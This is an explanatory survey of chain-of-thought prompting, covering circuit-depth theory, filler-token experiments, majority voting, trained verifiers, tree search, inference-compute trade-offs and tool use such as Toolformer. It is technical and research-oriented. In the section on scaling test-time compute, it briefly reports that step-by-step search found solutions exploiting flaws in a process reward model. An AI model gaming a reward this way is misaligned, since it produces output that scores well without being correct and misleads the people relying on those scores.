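The earliest experiments with chain-of-thought prompting included losses in accuracy. Wei and colleagues found that it lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 79.5% to 73.5%. Kojima and colleagues saw a similar drop and read some of the output. One question asked what someone needs to do to get in shape. The model reasoned sensibly about exercise, food and sleep, but then chose three of the five options when the benchmark accepts only one.

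The effect of chain of thought varies between models on some tasks. One part of MuSR has the model assign people to jobs according to their skills and how well they get on. Without solved examples in the prompt, Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 63.2% to 80.4% but lowered Microsoft's Phi-3 Small from 61.6% to 47.2% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 55.2% to 48.8%. With one solved example, chain of thought raised the same Gemini model from 54.4% to 90.0%. The final step of this task is hard to explain in an instruction but easier to show with an example, so the earlier drop was probably due more to the prompt than to reasoning.

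Other losses come from how answers are marked. On PIQA, which tests knowledge of how everyday objects behave, Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 89.8% to 84.6% with chain-of-thought prompting. The software that extracts answers failed on 4.6% of its responses with reasoning and 0.1% of its direct ones. If those failures counted as errors, they explain most of the drop. The same problem can inflate a gain. GPT-4o Mini improved by 10.7 points on a set of school science questions, but the software had failed to read 10% of its direct answers. Gains and losses of a few points in this literature therefore deserve some suspicion, but a rise from 18.5% to 85.4% is far too large to explain this way.

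### Counting the extra computation

All these comparisons give chain of thought more computation than direct answering. In Sprague and colleagues' tests, a direct answer began within the first 60 characters of the response, whereas a chain of thought ran much longer. If a chain takes 200 tokens and a direct answer takes 5, a model could generate 40 direct answers with the same number of output tokens, ignoring the computation needed to read the prompt. A scaffold could, for example, vary the prompt and combine the answers. Sprague and colleagues raise this objection and say that a truly fair comparison would match the computation. For this reason, they do not count the 0.7-point gain outside symbolic tasks as a success for the method.

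The objection has less force for the large gains on arithmetic. Wei and colleagues tested a prompt that made LaMDA write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. LaMDA scored 6.4% on GSM8K with the dots, 6.5% when answering directly and 14.3% with chain of thought, so the extra tokens alone did not improve its accuracy. The test does not fully match the computation used in chain of thought, because a written solution is longer than its equation. It also does not show how well the model would do if it used the same amount of computation for many separate attempts.

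### Models that reason without being asked

The meaning of "the gain from chain of thought" has changed since 2022. At that time a model given a plain question usually answered at once, so the gain was what a user got by asking for reasoning. By 2024, as Sprague and colleagues note, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps by default when given a reasoning problem, so the researchers had to tell models to answer immediately to measure direct answering. GPT-4o scored 58.8% on GSM8K when answering directly and 95.8% with chain of thought. The difference is therefore the accuracy it lost when told not to reason, and a user who typed in the question would probably have received the reasoning anyway.

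*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) traces the development of chain-of-thought reasoning from the first prompts to OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to produce a separate stretch of reasoning before each answer. Evaluations of such models need to measure the effect of this built-in reasoning separately from the effect of an explicit instruction to reason.

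There is little evidence on the chain-of-thought instruction. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes research in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' scores on various cognitive-psychology tasks. Scores also fell, but by less, for models without built-in reasoning. This account is second-hand and covers only one kind of task, so the result may not hold for mathematics or programming.

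The guide nevertheless recommends telling current models to "think hard", because many of them determine how long to reason. In one of its examples, ChatGPT-5 had to count references. It reasoned for less than five seconds and gave the wrong answer, 77. In a new conversation, it reasoned for about 400 seconds and got the count right. Two runs are weak evidence, but the advice is compatible with the psychology results, because asking for more effort can change how many steps a model writes even when asking for steps is redundant.

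*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared the same models with and without their built-in reasoning stage, using a prompt that made them skip it and go straight to the solution. The measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. As k increased, the models that skipped the stage did as well as those that used it, or better, with far fewer tokens. When both had similar token budgets, skipping the stage gave better results at most values of k.

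This matched comparison, which the earlier studies lacked, suggests that several short attempts can replace much of the benefit of one long chain of thought. But a model that skips its reasoning stage can still write out steps in its solution, so it is not answering directly in the sense of the 2022 experiments. Pass@k also gives credit for a correct attempt even if nobody knows which one is correct. Someone who needs a single answer benefits only if the scaffold can identify the correct attempt, such as by running a test that the correct solution will pass.

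## Why writing out intermediate steps improves answers

Chain-of-thought prompting helps most when a problem involves calculating and keeping track of intermediate results. The leading explanation is that a model can do only a limited number of sequential steps to produce each token, so writing more tokens lets it do more steps.

### How written tokens add sequential work

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. Each layer copies information between positions in the text (an operation called attention) and then transforms the result at each position. The top layer produces the probabilities for the next token. Running the text through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

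During a forward pass, a layer can use only what the layers below it have already computed. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a transformer as a wide but shallow circuit. A longer prompt adds positions to process in parallel, but no layers. When the model writes a token, the software adds it to the text, so the first layer of the next pass can use a result from the last layer of the previous one. A model that writes 200 tokens makes 200 passes in sequence, and each can build on the ones before.

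Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 5. A model that writes the ball's position after every swap produces "3, 4, 4, 2, 2". Each number depends only on the previous position and one swap, so the thousandth swap is no harder to track than the first.

A model that answers directly has to process the whole sequence of swaps in one pass. It can use fewer layers than there are swaps by merging neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merging the results, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds of merging and 1,024 take ten. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough sequence needs more rounds than the model can perform. Some questions have a shortcut. For instance, a model can tell whether the number of swaps was odd by counting them, without tracking their order. Theorists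 doubt that any such shortcut exists for composing arbitrary rearrangements of five objects.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the running result after each rearrangement solved the task. Written steps also provide more training feedback. To test whether this explained the improvement, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. Those models did much worse, which suggests that the benefit came from reusing the results.

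### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory groups problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, n. Several of these groups, called classes, are defined using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. "Polynomial" means bounded by some power of n, such as n².

| Class | What is enough to solve its problems |
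|---|---|
| AC⁰ | A polynomial-size circuit of fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that can read any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which make counting possible |
| NC¹ | A polynomial-size circuit of two-input gates, with depth proportional to log n |
| L | A program with memory proportional to log n |
| P | A program that runs in polynomial time |
| P/poly | A polynomial-size circuit of any depth, with a different circuit allowed for each n |

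Each class contains the ones above it. Composing rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If a TC⁰ circuit could do it, the two classes would be equal, contrary to the standard conjecture.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier result that a transformer answering directly can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the numbers inside it have roughly log n bits. If the conjecture holds, no choice of parameters lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers follow the ball through sequences of every length in one pass. They then ask what written tokens add:

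- With about log n tokens, the model stays within L. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem where so few tokens would help.
- With a number of tokens proportional to n, it can follow any process that moves among a fixed set of states, as the ball does.
- With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. For example, attention has to give equal weight to every position it selects, and each layer needs an extra step before it rescales its input. The limits hold with or without these changes.

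Li and colleagues instead assume that numbers have a fixed number of bits and that the model rounds after every addition, which is closer to real hardware. Direct answering then falls within AC⁰, which is too weak even to tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, and this limit doesn't depend on any conjecture. With T written tokens, however, such a transformer can reproduce any circuit of T gates by writing the output of one gate per token. Attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer combines them. Polynomially many tokens therefore reach all of P/poly. Writing only log n tokens adds nothing, because a chain that short has only polynomially many possible versions, and a fixed-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

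These constructions don't look much like the reasoning a chatbot writes. An earlier proof by Feng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), comes closer. It shows that a transformer of constant size can solve certain mathematical tasks by writing a derivation in ordinary notation. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, these tasks include a modular arithmetic problem that transformers probably cannot solve without the derivation.

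### From possible parameters to trained models

A proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that training will find them. In Li and colleagues' construction, the model's position encodings (the numbers that mark each token's position) contain a description of the whole circuit, and each input length can have a different model. The negative results apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and don't predict whether a particular model will fail at 10 steps or 10,000.

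He and colleagues tried to bring the theory closer to trained models. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of a given size can reach. If an experimenter replaces a model's chain of thought with text that ignores its content, only a fixed number of passes remains, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling however the model was trained. Their main test was a version of the cups problem with 60 possible answers, for which the ceiling on long inputs is about 1 in 60. (At the precision they assume, this must depend on a conjecture such as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because an unconditional proof would settle that question.)

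Small transformers trained to write out the running result solved every sequence of up to 128 rearrangements. When filler replaced these written results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Other models had to compute the answer in one pass, though they received feedback on the running result at every position during training. Models with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110.

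The researchers also described the problem in words to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter version got 62% right on sequences of four rearrangements and 29% on sequences of eight. Without the chain, no Qwen3 model scored above 3% at any length. He and colleagues count this as confirmation, but the theoretical limit can't explain these failures. A two-layer model trained on the task can handle four rearrangements, and the Qwen3 models did just as badly on easier versions that fixed-depth circuits can solve at any length. They had evidently not learned to do this kind of work in one pass, at least when they had to look up each move in a long table in the prompt. So models can need written steps even on problems well within the theoretical limit.

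Results on mathematics benchmarks are also hard to interpret. Erasing the chain lowered reasoning models' scores on competition-style problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences lowered scores by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered them as much as erasing it. When Qwen3-32B could keep only the first half of its chain on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 33%, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of those halves. These models clearly work out their answers as they write. But nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks, and a model trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when it is given filler and made to answer, so the drop may overstate how many of the problems require sequential work.

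### Linking facts that rarely appear together

Prystawski and colleagues offer an explanation based on training data in *Why think step by step?* (2023). Text, like human experience, tends to put related things close together. Many documents link France to Paris, and many link Paris to its climate, but fewer discuss the climate of "the capital of France". If the climate C depends on the country A only through the city B, then

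P(C | A) = Σ P(B | A) × P(C | B), summed over the possible cities.

A model may estimate both factors on the right well and still estimate the left side badly, because A and C rarely appear together in its training data. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" lets it use the two links it has learned. Extra layers would not supply the missing training examples, so this reason for writing steps is separate from the limit on depth.

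Recent models struggle to link facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, using only facts that each model knew. They scored 37% to 64% on questions that required linking two facts, and at most 12% on questions that required four or more. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, they scored at least 94% on chains of up to three facts. No training document can have connected the invented names, so these models have some general ability to link facts in one pass. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in retrieving the facts from memory. Ordinary pretraining seems to develop the ability to link facts slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens scored only about 50% on a very simple two-step question about birth years, where guessing would score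 33%.

The number of layers in a model may explain part of the retrieval problem. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes work by Biran and colleagues, who found that models identify the linking fact in early layers and look up the next one in later layers. Copying internal states from late layers back into early ones corrected up to 66% of wrong answers. This suggests that a model sometimes finds "Paris" only after the layers that could look up its climate. Writing the word down would solve both this problem and the one in the training data.

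### Experiments with filler tokens

Researchers can use meaningless tokens, such as rows of dots, to separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of readable intermediate results. Filler gives the model more positions to work on, but its text is fixed in advance, so nothing the model computes in its last layer returns to its first. Filler therefore adds width but not depth, as He and colleagues put it.

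Early models gained little from filler text such as dots. Wei and colleagues found that dots did not help LaMDA, and Brauer and colleagues report that Lanham and colleagues likewise found no benefit from replacing a chain of thought with full stops. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only if their training includes worked solutions that break down into independent parts.

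Larger models have since become able to benefit from filler text without special training. According to Brauer and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues tested two open models that had no reinforcement learning for chain of thought. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on adding a number to a recalled fact and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on adding two recalled facts. Filler gave no benefit when it came before the question, because the model did not yet have a problem to work on.

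Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the model computes at these positions, using a technique that translates its internal state at each layer into the token that state most resembles. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first value appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. Copying the internal states at the filler positions from one system of equations to another changed the answer 35% of the time, so the model was using them. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

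The gain from filler on systems of equations is consistent with the theory, even though each equation builds on another, because these systems are short enough to fit within the model's layers. The filler seems to spread a single pass over more positions. On He and colleagues' long rearrangement problems, filler did no better than an empty chain.

### What recent models can do without writing

A time horizon can summarize how well a model performs without written reasoning. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its earlier GPT-5.5. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes and Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for Astra on mathematics alone.

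The estimate is fragile because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to fit a curve well. The horizon was 2.5 hours using the short-answer benchmarks alone. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of much longer tasks, and assuming Astra failed them all, reduced it to 19 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon is also uncertain, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour.

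The raw scores are better evidence of improvement, though Astra's different prompt may have helped. The direct-answer score on competition mathematics rose from 39% for GPT-5.5 to 77% for Astra, which leaves at most 23 points for written reasoning to add. Having Astra read 500 counting tokens first gained 12 of those points. The Sudoku score rose only from 25% to 31%.

Time horizons are also a poor guide to how many steps a model can take in sequence. Subramani asked Astra and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and find the element with that atomic number. The models could write only the element's name. Astra was always right, and Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question called Belgrade the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also replaced the Danube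 with the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra fell to 20%. Subramani thinks someone who knew the facts could answer such questions in under two minutes.

Astra may also send each token through the same layers more than once. Press reports before its release described it as this kind of model, called a looped transformer. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thinks this is likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, much of the improvement probably comes from using the available depth better. Subramani suggests that looping could help with this by giving a model another chance to retrieve facts in its early layers. The theorems still apply to a model with a fixed number of loops, because its depth is also fixed. If the number of loops grew with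 the length of the problem, the argument by He and colleagues implies that the loops could replace written steps.

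## Sampling many answers and choosing among them

Chain-of-thought prompting uses extra computation on a single attempt. A scaffold can instead run the model on the same task many times and return one of the answers. With enough attempts, models often produce at least one correct answer, but picking it out is much harder unless the scaffold has a reliable way to check answers.

### Finding a correct answer and picking it

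Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the term "coverage" for the share of problems on which at least one sample is correct. With k samples per problem, this is the same as pass@k. Drawing exactly k samples and counting the solved problems gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the problems,

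where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three samples and 56 ways to pick three wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 53.3%. A tempting shortcut is to take the 20% success rate and calculate 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. On average this comes out too low, because it amounts to putting each sample back before drawing the next, so the same wrong sample can count more than once.

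Pass@k also depends on how failures are spread across problems. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others stays at 50% for any k.

The final score is coverage multiplied by the chance that the scaffold picks a correct sample when there is one. Chen and colleagues measured both for Codex-S, an early coding model, on HumanEval. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% had a correct program among 100 samples. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token raised the score to only 44.5%, a gain of about 7 of the 40 points available.

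### Majority voting

The simplest way to choose is to take a vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used the worked examples from the first chain-of-thought experiments, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, and returned the most common final answer. They reasoned that correct chains should agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. PaLM's most probable chain left out the last 15 miles and answered 40, but two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways.

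| GSM8K | One chain of thought | Vote of 40 chains | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% | +3.2 | +0.61 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% | +10.6 | +0.62 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% | +17.9 | +0.81 |

Wang and colleagues stress that larger models gain more. This is true in percentage points, but the difference is modest in log-odds.

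Voting on 40 chains takes about 40 times as much generated text as writing one, though 5 or 10 chains provide most of the gain. The number of answers does not explain the improvement by itself. When the researchers instead produced 40 answers by shuffling the examples in the prompt and taking the most probable chain each time, LaMDA scored only 19.2%. The chains have to differ for voting to help much. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it does not directly apply to essays or patches. (Agents can also debate their answers before voting, a method that belongs with teams of agents.)

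More votes cannot help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A majority vote over five samples raises accuracy to 68% on the first half and lowers it to 32% on the second. With 41 samples, the figures are about 90% and 10%. Average accuracy stays at 50%, even though five samples include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

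### Trained verifiers

A verifier is a test, program or model that judges whether a candidate answer is correct, and it can in principle pick out a correct answer that appears only once. Cobbe and colleagues trained one for GSM8K in 2021. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct. On a new problem, the scaffold generates 100 solutions and returns the one with the highest predicted probability. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling.

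With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate this gain with a 30-fold increase in model size. (*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) later expressed such gains as extra training compute.) But the smaller system uses more computation to answer a question. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so writing 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter model and scoring them with a verifier of the same size takes about 2 × 100 × 6 = 1,200 units, compared with 175 for one solution from the larger model.

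Accuracy rose as the scaffold generated more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then fell. A larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. With 100 solutions, the best results came from a vote among the three to five that the verifier scored highest.

### Searching over partial solutions

Voting and best-of-n compare finished answers, so an early mistake wastes the rest of an attempt. Tree search evaluates unfinished attempts and continues only the promising ones. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The search works as follows:

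1. The model proposes possible next equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. The model judges three times whether each set of remaining numbers is sure to reach 24, might reach it or cannot.
3. The scaffold keeps the five most promising sets and returns to step 1, until each has three equations.

GPT-4 solved 4% of the games with one chain of thought, 9% with a vote among 100 chains and 74% with tree search. In 49% of the games, at least one of the 100 chains was correct. This is the most informative figure to compare with tree search, because a program can easily check an equation and so find a correct chain. The 100 chains cost $0.47 per game and the tree search $0.74. About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation, which explains why evaluating partial solutions helped.

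This game suits tree search unusually well, and an ordinary program can solve it by trying every combination. On 100 GSM8K problems, a generic version of the method raised GPT-4's score only from 86% to 90%. Proposing good steps mattered more than judging them. The system solved 64% of the games when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 judged them, but 31% when the roles were swapped. Cobbe and colleagues similarly found that a large generator with a small verifier beat a small generator with a large verifier.

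Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, extended tree search to agents that act and receive feedback. Their method, LATS, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm known from Go programs. Each node of the tree is the record of an attempt so far. Starting from the root, the scaffold repeatedly moves to the child node s with the highest value of

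V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s)),

where V(s) is the estimated value of the node, N(s) counts visits to it, N(p) counts visits to its parent, and w is a constant. The second term favours nodes that the search has rarely visited. At the end of the branch, the model proposes several actions and the scaffold carries them out. The scaffold scores the results by combining the model's own rating with how often the model proposed the same action. It then follows the best branch to a conclusion and updates V for every node along the way. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong, which the scaffold includes in later prompts.

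LATS raised GPT-4's HumanEval score from 80.1% to 92.7%. Each action in the search was a whole program, the feedback came from tests that a model had written, and the search could generate 40 programs per problem. But Reflexion, a simpler loop that retries with written notes and no tree search, had already reached 91.0%, a difference of about three problems. Tree search seemed to matter more with GPT-3.5, where LATS scored 83.8% and Reflexion 68.1%.

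On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia passages, LATS answered 63% of 100 questions with GPT-3.5, and a successful search used about 173,000 tokens. ReAct, the early agent loop, produced at least one correct answer for 42% of questions when given 250 separate attempts at each. The test environment gave both methods feedback on whether each answer was right, which a real user could not provide. LATS also has to return to earlier states, which is easy when the state is just text but impossible after an action such as sending an email.

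### Hundreds or thousands of attempts

Brown and colleagues sampled independent attempts without any search and found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose smoothly with the number of samples k. For most models and tasks, coverage roughly followed exp(a·kᵇ), where a and b are fitted negative constants. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 SWE-bench tasks that each require changes to only one file, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. A curve of this form through the two DeepSeek scores predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%.

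The 56% measures coverage, the share of tasks where at least one attempt passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A developer fixing a new bug usually doesn't have those tests. The study's cost comparison also relies on them. Five DeepSeek attempts per task solved 29.6% of tasks for a total of $10.80, while one Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt per task solved 26.7% for $51. DeepSeek is the better value only if the developer can tell which of the five patches works.

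Drawing more samples helps little without a good way to choose among them, as results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from Llama 3 8B from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried choosing answers by voting, by the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and by votes weighted by those scores. With the same increase in samples, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems correct, about one more problem out of 128.

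Some of this coverage may be luck. The tiny model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample but had 57% coverage with 10,000. Many of the answers are small whole numbers, so it probably guessed many of the ones it got right. Luck seems to matter less for larger models on easier problems. The researchers read 105 of Llama 3 8B's chains that led to correct GSM8K answers and judged over 90% to be sound.

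Choosing is easy in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. A scaffold can generate proofs until the checker accepts one, so any gain in coverage is also a gain in problems solved. On 130 formal problems, Llama 3 8B with repeated attempts outscored the much stronger GPT-4o with one attempt at each. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal problems into Lean so that their proofs can be checked too, although the checker would not confirm that the translation was accurate.

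### How false positives limit the gain

Software tests are weaker than proof checkers because an incorrect program can pass them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that such false positives limit accuracy however many samples a scaffold draws. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct and passes the tests, and q the chance that it is wrong but passes. If the scaffold returns the first of up to k samples that passes, its chance of returning a correct one is

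p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᵏ].

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, accuracy is 30% for one sample, 69% for five and 75% for twenty. It cannot exceed 75%, because a quarter of the samples that pass are wrong. Drawing more samples therefore cannot match a stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt. With a perfect verifier, q is zero and the limit is 100%.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval, using the original tests to select programs and a much larger set to judge them. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution that converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Several models could not match a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited samples.

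The best number of attempts is lower still if a wrong program does harm. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this test, even with free computation. This is because the model soon solves the easy tasks, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy (p = 0.8, q = 0.01) and half are hard (p = 0.02, q = 0.04). The average net benefit per task is 0.31 with one attempt, 0.32 with two, 0.27 with three and −0.70 with unlimited attempts.

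A handful of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect, so better tests would raise the limit. People wrote the tests in this experiment, but scaffolds often have to rely on model-written tests, which can also reject correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues did not measure how such tests would change the result.

### Inference compute in place of a larger model

A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model or have a smaller one use more computation on each answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared these options on MATH in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They tried two ways to use more inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. One method was a search guided by a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and the other had the model revise its answer repeatedly. They fine-tuned models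 for both tasks because prompting alone did not work well, so the gains do not come purely from the scaffold.

The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. Revision worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. About 38% of correct answers became incorrect at the next revision, so the scaffold still had to choose among the versions. Searching step by step helped on fairly hard questions but lowered accuracy on easy ones as the budget grew, apparently because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the reward model. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing. On the hardest fifth of questions, no search method made much progress.

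Choosing the method by question difficulty matched or nearly matched best-of-n with as few as a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64. However, Snell and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question from 2,048 samples and did not count the compute this used. The result therefore shows how many samples a scaffold could avoid if it could estimate difficulty with little compute.

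They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger at equal total computation. If pretraining the small model takes computation X and all the answers it will ever give take Y, the larger model needs about 14(X + Y). For the same total, the small model can spend 14 + 13X/Y times as much on each answer. That is 144 times as much if X is ten times Y, but only about 15 times as much if Y is ten times X. The small model with extra inference often did better when total inference was small compared with pretraining. The larger model did better on hard questions when there were many to answer.

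Later work reports more extreme substitutions of small models for large ones. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model could outperform a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 MATH problems, and that a 7-billion-parameter model could beat the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The best strategy again depended on the problem's difficulty, and also on the model and the process reward model. These results are on mathematics with short final answers, so they do not establish that small models can replace large ones in general.

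With a reasoning model, a scaffold can also generate either one longer chain or several parallel ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, using s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on the same 500 problems. Lengthening the chain took fewer tokens than majority voting to reach a given accuracy, which makes it cheaper for anyone who pays by the token. But voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster, because a computer can generate separate chains at the same time.

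## Giving models calculators, code and search

Drawing more samples gives a model more chances to be right, but every sample relies on the same knowledge and the same unreliable arithmetic. A tool can supply a fact the model never learned or do a calculation it would get wrong. Some of the gains are very large, but they depend on the model calling the right tool and using the result well.

### How a tool call works

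Before the model starts, the scaffold puts a description of each tool into the prompt. For the username bug, one description might be "search(text): returns every line in the repository that contains the text, with its file name". The model makes a request in a fixed format:

`{"tool": "search", "text": "]+$"}`

The scaffold recognises the format of the tool call, pauses the model, runs the search and adds the matching lines to the text. The model then continues writing and can use those lines. The model never runs anything itself, so a tool call has no effect until other software acts on it.

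*ParaTool* (2026) notes that detailed tool documentation in the prompt makes each run more expensive and the model more likely to make things up. Developers can instead fine-tune the model on tool use, or combine the two approaches. The Model Context Protocol, which *tok* (2026) describes, is a common standard for offering tools to models.

Calculators and code interpreters compute exactly. Search engines, databases and calendars supply missing information. Other tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. (A Python interpreter can do all of this, depending on what the scaffold permits.)

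### Toolformer: learning when to call

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a 6.7-billion-parameter model called GPT-J to use five tools, with only a handful of human-written examples for each. The training data came from ordinary web text:

1. The model reads a few examples of text containing calls to a tool, then proposes places in new text where a call might help.
2. Software runs every proposed call.
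3. A filter keeps only the calls whose results make the following words easier to predict.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the original text with the surviving calls inserted.

The filter uses the model's prediction loss, L = −Σ wₜ ln pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The weights wₜ fall from 1/3 to 1/15 over five tokens and are zero after that. L⁺ is the loss when the model is given the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of the losses with no call and with the call but no result. The filter keeps a call if L⁻ − L⁺ is at least a chosen threshold.

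One text said that 400 out of 1400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator call just before "29" returns 0.29. Suppose this raises the probability of "29" from 5% to 90% and changes nothing else. The loss then falls by 1/3 × ln(0.90/0.05) = 0.96, enough to pass a filter with a threshold of 0.5 but not one with a threshold of 1. The filter makes mistakes. For instance, a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" lowered the loss by 0.92, although it returned facts about an old pop single that had nothing to do with the text.

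Schick and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned model with calls switched off and on:

| Benchmark | Main tool | Calls off | Calls on | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (facts) | Question answering | 34.9% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| ASDiv (word problems) | Calculator | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
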